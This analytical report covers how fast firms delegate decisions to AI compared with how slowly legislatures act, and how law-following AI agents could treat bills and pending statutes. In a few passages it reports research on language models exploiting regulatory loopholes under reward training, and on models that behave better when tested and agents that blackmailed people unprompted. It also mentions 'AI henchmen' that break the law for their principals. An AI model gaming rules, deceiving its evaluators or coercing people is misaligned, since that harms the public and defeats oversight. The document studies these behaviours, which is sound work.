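Suppose that software makes 5 per cent of the decisions in some field when legislators start work on a limit. The odds of delegation are the delegated share divided by the share that people still decide, here 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose these odds double every year. Growth of this kind is slow at first, fastest in the middle, and slow again as few decisions remain to hand over. In symbols, if the odds double every *d* months, then after *t* months they are

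*odds = (1/19) × 2^(t/d)*, and the delegated share is *odds / (1 + odds)*.

If software starts out making 5 per cent of decisions, the odds are 1 to 19. If those odds double every year, they reach 64 to 19 in the six years a law takes, and software then makes 77 per cent of decisions. If the odds double every four months, software reaches the same share even if the law takes only two years. If the law took three months, the share would be about 8 per cent.

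| Odds double every | Law takes 3 months | Law takes 2 years | Law takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 12 months | 6% | 17% | 77% |
| 4 months | 8% | 77% | Over 99% |

The 22-month row is based on how fast American firms have been adopting AI. A rise from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months implies that the odds double about every 22 months. The other two rates are assumptions. In practice many fields would level off well below 100 per cent, because customers or existing laws would keep people involved in some decisions.

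Starting early helps a lot. If legislators begin when software makes only 1 per cent of the decisions, then with yearly doubling it will make 39 per cent of them by the end of a six-year legislative process, compared with 77 per cent with a later start. But a share of 1 or 2 per cent rarely worries anyone. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about a quarter each year.

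### Must the law come too late?

Gradual disempowerment would be very hard to stop by law if all of the following claims were true:

1. Lawmakers act only after they can see harm.
2. Delegating decisions to AI does visible harm only after the practice has spread.
3. A law then takes years to pass and apply, and delegation continues in the meantime.
4. Delegation weakens the citizens who would otherwise demand the law.

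The law would then arrive after entrenchment, if it arrived at all.

Lawmakers have sometimes acted before harm occurred, as France did on automated decisions and Illinois did on biometric data. But early laws that imposed costs on many businesses, such as Colorado's first AI law and the EU's high-risk rules, were delayed or weakened before they applied. A limit on delegation to AI would also impose costs on many businesses, so although lawmakers don't always wait for harm, they probably would in this case.

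Harm to individuals often becomes visible early. Megan Garcia, for example, sued over her son's death when companion chatbots were still new. A loss of human influence is harder to see, because no single decision reveals it, but people may react before it is visible. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to how they interpret a technology, just as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Expectations about AI could likewise set off protests and political movements that would redirect its spread.

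Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is fair, since the feedback loops they describe mostly run in one direction. But it does not show that the opposition would win or target the right problem. A movement against chatbots in schools, for instance, would do nothing about automated lending.

Most laws take years to pass, and the full legal lag can be longer. For the Digital Markets Act, most of the lag came before anyone had proposed the law. The emergency statutes show that a legislature can act within weeks, but they passed after a sudden shock and mostly handed out money.

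The claim that delegation weakens citizens has the least evidence. The growth of swaps and gig work strengthened their defenders, who could then outspend their opponents, but it took nothing from voters, except that Uber's passengers had come to depend on the service. People who lose a job to software keep their vote and have a new reason to use it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a state funded by taxes on AI profits could ignore these voters, but that would happen late in the process, and the law might come earlier.

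It is also hard for all four claims to be true at once. If the odds of delegation doubled every four months, software's share of decisions could rise from 17 to 46 per cent in eight months, and people would notice the dismissals. If they doubled every 22 months, people would still be making two-thirds of decisions when a law that took six years to pass came into force. The argument is strongest at a speed between these, where change is too fast for a six-year law but gradual enough that no single month looks like an emergency. It therefore does not prove that law must come too late, but it gives good reason to expect that an ordinary law begun after the harm would come too late.

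### Delegated powers

Legislatures can save time by giving an agency the power to act before anyone knows exactly what it will have to do. England's lockdown and the Commission's order opening Android to rival AI services both relied on such powers. Agencies are not fast by default, as the American averages show, but a statute can make them faster. GAO analysed 123 major American rules. For 84 of them, agencies cited a statute that let them skip the usual published proposal, dictated the rule's content or set a deadline too short for a proposal.

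Giving an agency broad power has drawbacks. The Treasury could change its plan for the banks in 2008 because Congress had let it decide almost everything, and few people would want an agency to have that much freedom over every firm that uses software. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to grant a power over AI explicitly. An agency may also decline to use its power, or Congress may take it away, as it did from the CFTC in 2000.

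### Triggers

A law can contain a trigger that automatically brings a duty into force, like the one that halts trading. In the short article *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany proposes that legislatures pass sets of such rules now, arranged like a decision tree. If AI caused heavy job losses, one branch would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich. If it created jobs, another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Skladany also suggests sliding scales, such as tightening limits on access to medical research models as the models become more capable.

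The main attraction of such a law is that it would take effect sooner if AI spread faster. In the illustration, suppose a legislature had already required humans to decide some of a field's cases once software made 20 per cent of the decisions. The requirement would start after 27 months if software's share doubled every year, or after nine months if it doubled every four months. The legislature would not need to predict how fast AI would spread.

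AI companies already make voluntary if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to add a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) compares the tests for these abilities to tripwires and says they partly avoid the need for forecasts. This helps because governments plan badly for uncertain risks. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, for instance, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. But these commitments make state capacity more important, since a government has to respond when a tripwire goes off. Skladany objects that they don't cover every developer and carry no penalties, and that private companies decide what is safe enough.

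Firms would have a reason to distort the figures on how many decisions their software makes. An insurer whose software made 21 per cent of its decisions could lower the reported share by having an employee click "approve" on a few hundred of them. A legislature can also postpone a trigger, as the EU postponed its high-risk rules, but it would have to do so openly and by a vote.

### Expiry dates

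When a rule has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must win a vote. The British Parliament limited most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers to two years, and they lapsed. Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry dates make a hurried law easier to accept, but they do not guarantee that legislators will reconsider it.

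A legislature could put the expiry date on the permission to use AI instead of on the restriction. It might let insurers automate claims for three years at a time, and they would have to go back to human decisions unless the legislature renewed the permission. The EU approves pesticide ingredients for limited periods too. Its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the safety review was late, so the Commission extended the approval for a year and then renewed it for ten. Insurers would probably count on a similar extension, and the legislature could hardly refuse if they had dismissed all their reviewers by then.

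### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the research institute LawAI, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate it well later. They call this "radical optionality". Governments would hire experts, build secure testing facilities, collect information from developers and give regulators flexible powers.

Winter and Bullock make four assumptions. AI as transformative as the industrial revolution has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Any technology as important to the military as AI will need some government oversight. It takes governments years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until they need it. If these assumptions are right, Winter and Bullock think almost any expense is worthwhile, even if most of the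 money turns out to be wasted.

They reject detailed early rules because governments have been bad at predicting technology. They cite, for example, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for home taping and the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also argue that supporters of stricter laws should back the plan anyway, because a ban on advanced AI has no realistic chance of passing soon.

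Radical optionality would shorten the time needed to recognise a problem and write a rule, but it suits sudden dangers better than gradual delegation. While the government builds its expertise, firms can keep dismissing the people who used to make decisions, which makes the delegation harder to reverse. A regulator would keep its options open only if firms also had to keep some people who could make those decisions, like the hypothetical insurance office that kept eight reviewers. That would cost businesses money, whereas Winter and Bullock want the cost to fall almost entirely on taxpayers.

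### Language models and loopholes

Rules written in advance give people time to find weak points in them. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, partly based on how fast the chips exchanged data. A month later, Nvidia announced a chip with slower connections for the Chinese market, and the government did not close the gap until October 2023.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether language models would find such gaps unprompted. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 used real rules, such as those on insider trading and drug patents, without the later amendments that had closed known loopholes. The other 40 had planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

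The model read the rules and the scoring method, then wrote a plan. A second model worked out the plan's consequences and scored it. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then made the first model more likely to write high-scoring plans. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. When a plan exploited one, the system added a rule to close it, called a patch, and the model tried again.

The trained model's plans matched 61.25 per cent of the removed amendments. In a simulation of airline tickets, one plan involved buying a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the real destination and getting off at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage so that no bags would go on to the final city. That plan alone matched nine of the ten amendments. In the drug-patent system, the model first found a loophole that Congress had closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then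 others that Congress had considered closing but had not closed by 2026.

In five systems that ran for 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes despite the patches, often by adapting the same trick to the wording of the latest patch. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. When asked to criticise its own plans, the model flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes.

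The 61.25 per cent probably overstates what the training added. The historical loopholes were public, so the model may have learned about them before the experiment. Without the training, it matched 53.75 per cent by writing many plans. In the systems with planted loopholes, training did no better than the best simpler search method. Liu and colleagues also used language models to simulate the consequences and judge the matches, though human reviewers agreed with the judge in 93 of 100 sampled cases. They tested fairly small models, not the leading commercial ones.

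The failure of patching matters more for the pacing problem. If firms can find a new gap in weeks and a legislature takes 20 months to amend a law, detailed rules will soon stop working. Broad standards last longer because a court can look past a firm's contracts to what it actually does, as the UK Supreme Court did with Uber. But courts are slow and would have to consider each new scheme separately. Liu and colleagues suggest using the same method on a draft rule before it takes effect, with human experts checking the model's findings.

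### Laws drafted by AI

If legislatures are slow, they could let AI write laws. Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives examples. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI to draft national laws, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to do the same for regulations.

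Drafting laws faster with AI would save less time than it seems. The Treasury's first version of the bank rescue was three pages long, and the EU spent much of the AI Act's 38 months negotiating over what it should cover. AI might save more time in American agencies, which have to read and answer public comments before they issue most rules.

Kolt is more concerned about who would write the law. Most AI agents rely on a few models, so the same biases and mistakes could appear in statutes and in the judgments that interpret them. An AI that helped to write rules for AI could make them lenient towards itself. Claude's "constitution", which Anthropic uses to guide the model's behaviour, already credits several Claude models as contributors. If AI systems wrote rules faster than people could read them, or based them on reasoning people could not follow, nobody could be sure what the law was.

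Following Kulveit and colleagues, he fears that people will no longer be able to take part in their own legal system, and he calls this possible result "legal disempowerment". It would defeat the purpose of faster lawmaking, because legislatures would be delegating their own decisions to control how others delegate.

The danger depends on what legislators ask the AI to do. A legislator who asks it to search a bill for loopholes still decides what the bill should achieve, but one who asks it how to balance the interests of claimants and insurers, and then votes for its answer, has given up much of that choice. Legislators already vote on bills they have not read, but the people who write those bills answer to legislators or ministers, whom voters can remove.

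### Slowing AI itself

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed giving institutions more time by asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He worried about AI systems that help build better ones and about swarms of agents acting against people's intentions. According to Mondaq's summary of the plan, companies and countries would coordinate on the pace, and outside evaluators would check that developers kept their safety commitments. Competing companies would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law to coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

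Governments responded in different ways. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could help. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that officials were divided at a meeting to prepare her speech, with some focused on using AI for economic gain and others on its dangers. In Britain, a parliamentary committee called the existing rules "patchy and confused" and asked for a new law, but the government had not yet published a consultation on one. President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, though at the end of September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while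 lobbying for new rules, because both the exemptions and the rules could keep out smaller rivals.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the largest developers to improve their products more slowly is the kind that antitrust law exists to stop. Outside evaluators would make it easier to tell a safety measure from a cartel. But the plan to give lawmakers more time depends on them first granting the exemption, because without it each company has to slow down alone and risk losing customers.

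A slowdown could still help considerably if it worked. In the illustration, lengthening the doubling time from four months to a year means that firms have delegated 17 per cent of decisions, instead of 77, by the time a law that takes two years to pass is in place. But the illustration is about how fast firms delegate decisions to models, whereas Amodei's proposal aims to slow the improvement of the models themselves. Most firms have not yet made full use of the models they can already buy, so they could keep delegating decisions for years after progress at the leading companies had slowed.

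## What a law-following AI should do before a law binds

Even with faster lawmaking, firms will give AI agents tasks that a law is about to restrict. What the agents do depends on how developers design them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for this design, but it concentrates on law already in force. It leaves open how an agent should treat a bill, or a statute that has passed but does not yet apply.

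### Duties without rights

Modern law addresses its commands to people and the organisations they run. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that an AI agent therefore cannot break the law today any more than a cow can. O'Keefe and colleagues would change this by treating AI agents as "legal actors". The law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent and impose duties on it, but would not have to give it rights. Their reason is that an agent can read a statute, work out whether an action would violate it and choose a different action. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

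Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that engineers would have to translate each rule into code, so they expected machines to obey only a few fixed constraints. Language models can read laws as written. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want AI agents to be generally disposed to obey the law, above all the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals loyally and break the law whenever this helps the principal and seems safe. A henchman would still avoid offences that are easy to trace, because a lawsuit would cost its principal money.

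Under the proposal, people would remain answerable for an agent's design. A legislature could make developers or users liable after an AI henchman does harm, or require them to show before deployment that the agent follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues find the case for advance testing strongest in government, where officials are often immune from damages and where an AI agent, unlike a soldier or a tax inspector, does not fear prison. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan have no strong view on whether the law should forbid private firms to use henchmen, since the police and civil courts can restrain firms more than they can restrain government.

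Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that the easiest part of the proposal is giving AI agents legal duties without legal personhood. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, yet they hold their own assets, need a regulator's approval and can face sanctions. At the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, some participants thought that duties for AI agents would divert attention from the companies that build them. Others doubted that a court could fairly decide whether an agent had broken the law without giving it some rights, such as the right to a lawyer or an appeal.

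### Law instead of a developer's values

Developers try to make an agent do what its principal intends. Because the principal may intend harm, they usually also add ethical constraints of their own choosing. In early 2024, after Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused AI companies of imposing their employees' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer constraints drawn from law. Elected legislators voted for these constraints, independent courts review them, and there is an established procedure for settling disagreements about what they mean, which ethics lacks.

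This argument from legitimacy is also the main obstacle to extending the proposal to pending law, since a bill may have the support of only one legislator. But no law yet binds AI agents themselves, so even an agent that refuses to commit fraud is following a rule written for someone else. Developers already ask agents to do more than the law requires of the agents themselves, and the dispute is over how much more.

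Hernandez Delgado doubts that law avoids the problem of choosing values. Statutes can lag behind society and reflect the biases of dominant groups. An agent that obeys only the letter of the law will look for ways around the wording, much as the trained models did in the loophole experiments. To obey the spirit of the law, it has to judge what the rule is for, which requires the contested moral reasoning that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. They accept that law is incomplete and do not want it to be the only constraint, so this objection weakens the contrast between law and values but does not refute their proposal.

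A further technical criticism is that agents may show what Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance", obeying the law under evaluation and stopping when oversight weakens. Experiments have found models that recognise a test and behave better while it lasts, and agents that resorted to blackmail without anyone prompting them to do harm. The proposed remedies are better tests and monitoring after deployment. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default and that nobody has a reliable method for making them do so.

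### Which laws, which court, how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open several questions whose answers also affect pending law. They think obeying every law would be too burdensome. It matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. They also expect that legislatures will need to pass new laws for AI agents, but do not explain what agents should do before those laws exist.

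When the law is unclear, the agent could reach its own conclusion, but it might adopt a highly unorthodox reading and act on it at scale. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but some rules that bind governments almost never reach a court, which leaves little to predict. The prediction must also exclude improper influence, so an agent may not reason that its plan is lawful because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon. American federal judges face a similar task when they predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law, and they could not properly base that prediction on a judge's corruption.

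O'Keefe and colleagues think agents should sometimes be able to take legal risks. Legislators write many rules assuming that people will not always follow them and officials will not always enforce them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency. The workshop participants added that a developer has to decide whether an agent should read statutes literally or by their purpose, and that this choice would apply automatically to millions of decisions. Centralisation is also a danger, because one judge's ruling could change the conduct of every law-following agent overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to randomly chosen panels of judges.

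### Why the target does not update itself in time

Kolt and colleagues survey the wider field of legal alignment, which studies how to design AI systems that operate by legal rules, principles and methods of interpretation. They claim that one advantage of law as an alignment target is that it updates "automatically". When a legislature amends a statute or a court reinterprets one, the agent's duties change too, and no company has to decide what its model should now value. But they acknowledge that technologies very different from today's will again raise the pacing problem.

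One practical difficulty is that a model trained in March has no information about a statute passed in June unless it can look up the current law or its developer adds the statute to its instructions. Developers can fix this fairly easily. But before a rule exists, there is nothing to look up, and a law-following agent carries out lawful delegation in full. If the hypothetical insurance office asks such an agent to take over its 60,000 claims, the agent may set up the software, draft the 40 reviewers' redundancy letters and cancel their training contract. It checks the notice periods and severance pay and finds no legal reason to refuse.

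Such an agent may even speed up the transfer. Kolt and colleagues argue that legal alignment could reduce the risk of liability and make AI more practical in fields such as health care and finance. A firm that trusts its agent not to commit fraud will give it more to do. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound on good conduct because law often doesn't address important questions. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt calls it reckless to wait for a solution and naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

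### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The two companies' published rules treat law differently. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but the January 2026 version relies more on judgement. Claude is meant to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws, pointing out when a plan seems mistaken and then respecting the principal's decision. Businesses that build on Claude may not have it take clearly illegal actions against their users, such as unlawful discrimination. Claude should also weigh the rule of law, among many other values, when a request could cause harm.

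Claude's constitution describes human conscience as a backstop for cases where the letter of the law would permit something terrible, and asks Claude to serve as one too. It also says that existing laws may fail to anticipate highly capable AI, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring it. These passages are mainly about people who seize or abuse power. A platform that lets software dismiss its drivers is a less extreme case, so Claude would have to weigh the drivers' interests against the platform's instructions.

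OpenAI's Model Spec has a firmer rule on obeying the law but gives less guidance for cases the law doesn't cover. Its models must not engage in illegal activity, and neither developers nor users can override this. The models must also not take it upon themselves to enforce law or morality, for instance by reporting a customer to the authorities. Where no law applies, they follow instructions within OpenAI's other rules, which include limiting side effects, especially irreversible ones.

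Neither document has a rule for bills or for statutes that do not yet apply. Soft law has the same gap. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should look for. It defined lawlessness by the legal duties of a person in the same position, who has no duty under a law that does not yet apply.

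### Four kinds of law that do not bind yet

A statute that legislators have passed but that does not yet apply is the most reliable guide to what is coming, because its text is public and a majority has voted for it. But the same majority chose the starting date, usually to give people time to prepare, so an agent that insists on compliance before that date overrides part of the law it is trying to follow. The date or the text may also change, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's 2024 law. An agent that had followed the Colorado law from the day the governor signed it would have spent two years on impact assessments that the state then dropped.

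Most bills never become law. American state legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted about 100 measures, so an agent that assumed every bill would pass would be wrong about nine times in ten. Even a bill that passes may change a lot first. The first draft of the EU AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the final version has one.

Anticipated law has no official text, and its likelihood varies widely. Germany has to implement the Platform Work Directive even though its government has published no draft, so a law is nearly certain and much of its content is already fixed. Whether lawmakers will limit the share of loans that software may decide is only a guess about politics. Announcements such as the British minister's 2004 warning on tax avoidance lie in between, because the government has committed itself to a result without settling the wording.

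Soft law may never become binding, but it can affect what binding law means today. Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian worker in Belgium, sought compensation for a hand disease that was not on the Belgian list of occupational illnesses, though the European Commission had recommended covering such diseases. In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice held that recommendations create no enforceable rights, but that national courts must take them into account when interpreting national law. Courts may also demand more than an industry's own standard, as one did of tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. An agent that predicts how a court would rule therefore has to treat soft law as evidence about its present duties.

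### Legal duties that start early

Three legal doctrines impose duties before a rule binds. The oldest written one is Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). A state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States, which has signed but never ratified the Vienna Convention, gave such notice in May 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

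The duty can protect private companies. In December 1993, less than two weeks before an agreement on free trade with Austria took effect, the Council of the EU imposed a tariff on gearboxes from a General Motors factory there. The EU had already approved the agreement. An EU court annulled the tariff in 1997, reasoning that traders could rely on the principle of good faith behind Article 18.

A similar rule applies to EU directives. In 1992 the government of Wallonia, a Belgian region, issued an order on hazardous waste while the deadline for an EU waste directive was still running, and the environmental group Inter-Environnement Wallonie challenged it. The Court of Justice ruled in December 1997 that a state need not implement a directive before the deadline, but until then it must not adopt measures liable to seriously compromise the result the directive requires. To decide whether a measure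 would do this, a national court can consider whether the government meant it to be final and how long its effects would last.

American towns use the pending ordinance doctrine, under which an official may refuse a building permit for a use that a proposed zoning rule would forbid. Without it, developers could rush to get permits before an announced change took effect. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Boron Oil v. Kimple* (1971) that the town must first have resolved to consider a particular rezoning scheme and advertised a public hearing on it. State law later protected developers who had already filed plans to subdivide land from the doctrine.

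All three doctrines require a formal public step before any duty arises, and the duty ends if the proposal fails. The treaty and directive rules only forbid a state from undermining the coming rule and don't require it to comply early. None of the three obliges a private company to follow a bill, so developers can use them as a model for designing agents but aren't legally required to.

### One order, four dispositions

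Suppose that in December 2026 a ride-hailing platform in Poland tells its AI agent to automate the dismissal of drivers. Software flags 200 drivers a week, and four employees spend 45 minutes on each case before deciding. The platform wants the software to close accounts without human review and the agent to prepare the dismissal of the four employees. The deadline for implementing the Platform Work Directive has passed, but Poland has only a draft law. In Italy, which has implemented the directive, the agent would have to refuse because a human must decide to close an account.

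In Poland, an agent that follows *binding law only* must still consider law other than the missing statute. The GDPR applies directly and restricts dismissal by software alone. If the platform can rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, it must still let drivers contest the decision before a person. Since the deadline passed, Polish courts have also had to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. If a city owned the platform, its drivers could probably enforce the directive's clear provisions against it directly. The agent should explain all this. But if it concludes that a court would accept the contract exception, it builds the system and prepares the dismissal of all four reviewers. Its conduct is predictable and respects the legislature's authority, but it helps entrench a practice that the Polish parliament will later have to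 undo.

With *early compliance*, the agent acts as if the directive already bound the platform and refuses to let the software close accounts. This protects drivers immediately, but the platform loses a choice the law still allows, and a rival with a less cautious agent saves four salaries. The agent must also fill in details that only national law can settle, and it would not know whether to follow the directive or the stricter Polish draft.

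An agent that *weighs by probability* would estimate how likely the law is and when it will apply. Suppose each reviewer costs €45,000 a year, and that replacements need nine months' training and cost €8,000 each to recruit. If the platform dismisses all four, it saves €15,000 a month but must start rehiring nine months before the law applies, at a recruitment cost of €32,000. When the law is certain to apply in *t* months, dismissal pays if

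*15,000 × (t − 9) > 32,000*,

which is true whenever the law is more than about 11 months away. Any doubt about the law makes dismissal look better still. The calculation thus mostly recommends what the platform wanted anyway.

The result changes if the agent counts the drivers' losses. Suppose the software wrongly removes four more drivers a week than the reviewers would, and each loses €1,000 before winning an appeal. That comes to €208,000 a year, more than the reviewers' salaries. But these drivers lose the money whether or not the law ever passes, so the probability of enactment no longer matters and the agent is judging what is right. Hernandez Delgado describes this slide from law to values.

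Another defect of forecasts is that they can influence the outcome when many firms use the same agent. If every platform's agent predicts that a law is unlikely and helps to dismiss the reviewers, the law becomes more expensive to apply and therefore less likely. Just as an agent should not count on a bribed judge, it should not count on a legal outcome that its principal is spending heavily to secure. In 2020, an agent working for Uber could have correctly predicted that California's voters would exempt the company from employment law, partly because Uber was spending heavily on the campaign.

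The remaining disposition is to *obey and warn*. The agent builds the system, but first tells the platform in writing what the directive requires, what the Polish draft adds and when they might apply. It records the reasons for each dismissal so that a person can reopen the case later. It suspends accounts instead of deleting them, and keeps the drivers' ratings and trip histories where data protection law allows. The redundancy letters are the hardest step to reverse, so before sending them the agent asks a named manager to confirm the decision and suggests keeping one reviewer, at €45,000 a year, who could train others. If the manager still wants all four dismissed, the agent complies.

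| Disposition | Response to the order in Poland | If the law applies in a year | If the law never applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law only | Automates within the GDPR, dismisses all reviewers | Platform must rebuild its review team | Platform has saved the full cost |
| Early compliance | Refuses to let software dismiss drivers | Platform is ready | Platform has paid for reviews that no law required |
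| Weigh by probability | Depends on the forecast, usually automates | Depends on the forecast | Depends on the forecast |
| Obey and warn | Automates, keeps records, asks before irreversible steps | Past cases can be reopened, and a reviewer may remain | Small cost for records and perhaps one salary |

Obeying and warning resembles the duty in *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* because it neither undermines the coming rule nor applies it early. It is also the easiest option to reconcile with Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which already favour raising concerns and avoiding irreversible effects. The agent must still follow the law in force, so it must refuse if it doubts that the contract exception applies.

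A manager can ignore the warning, just as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails. If every platform in Poland goes ahead anyway, the experienced reviewers will be gone when the law arrives. The written warning should still help the legislature, because a company that received it cannot easily claim later that it relied on the absence of a rule, which weakens its case for grandfathering. Some firms will therefore tell their agents not to write such warnings down, perhaps on their lawyers' advice. A developer could refuse to offer that option, but customers might then choose a competitor whose agent keeps no record. Only a legal duty to keep records would remove that temptation, and that duty would also require legislation.

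### Bills without authority, bills in conflict and bills as bait

Supporters of democracy have good reason to object that a bill has no authority. If agents obeyed bills, companies would be subject to rules nobody had voted for, and defeating a bill would come too late to matter. This is a strong argument against complying with bills early, but a weaker one against warning a manager about them, because the agent is then reporting news, as a lawyer does when telling a client what parliament is debating. Asking the manager for confirmation does give the bill a little force, but the manager still makes the final decision.

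The objection is even weaker for the directive. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it, and Poland missed the deadline through inaction, not because its parliament rejected anything. But a directive binds states, and the EU treaties leave it to national law to impose its duties on private companies. An agent that enforced the directive against a Polish firm would skip a step the treaties require.

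Bills also contradict one another. Dozens of American states have proposed different rules for the same software, while members of Congress have proposed suspending some of those rules. In Europe, the Platform Work Directive tightens the limits on automated decisions, whereas the Commission has proposed loosening those in the GDPR. An agent that tried to comply early with all of these could not act at all. An agent that warns instead can list the conflict and keep the reversible options open. It should not treat a proposed relaxation as permission, because the GDPR's present text binds until it is changed. Critics may call this biased towards regulation, since pending rules could add caution but never remove it. The bias is small if the agent only warns and asks for confirmation, since neither blocks a lawful order.

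If agents responded strongly to bills, people would file bills to steer the agents. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and most can introduce a bill with almost no political risk. One of them could slow automated lending across the country with a bill that had no chance of passing, or a company could ask a friendly legislator to propose a rule that hampered its rivals' agents. A threshold like the one in Pennsylvania would help. An agent might mention a bill only after a committee has held a hearing or one chamber has passed it, which would also keep the warnings few enough for managers to read. This would sometimes leave little notice. Colorado's replacement AI law, for example, passed eight days after its introduction.

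AI can also write bills, which makes steering easier to do and harder to trace. If agents gave weight to pending bills, an AI could influence them by getting someone to file its draft, even if the legislature never adopted it. If an agent only gives a warning, the draft does not control what the agent does, and the decision stays with a person whom drivers and voters can hold responsible.
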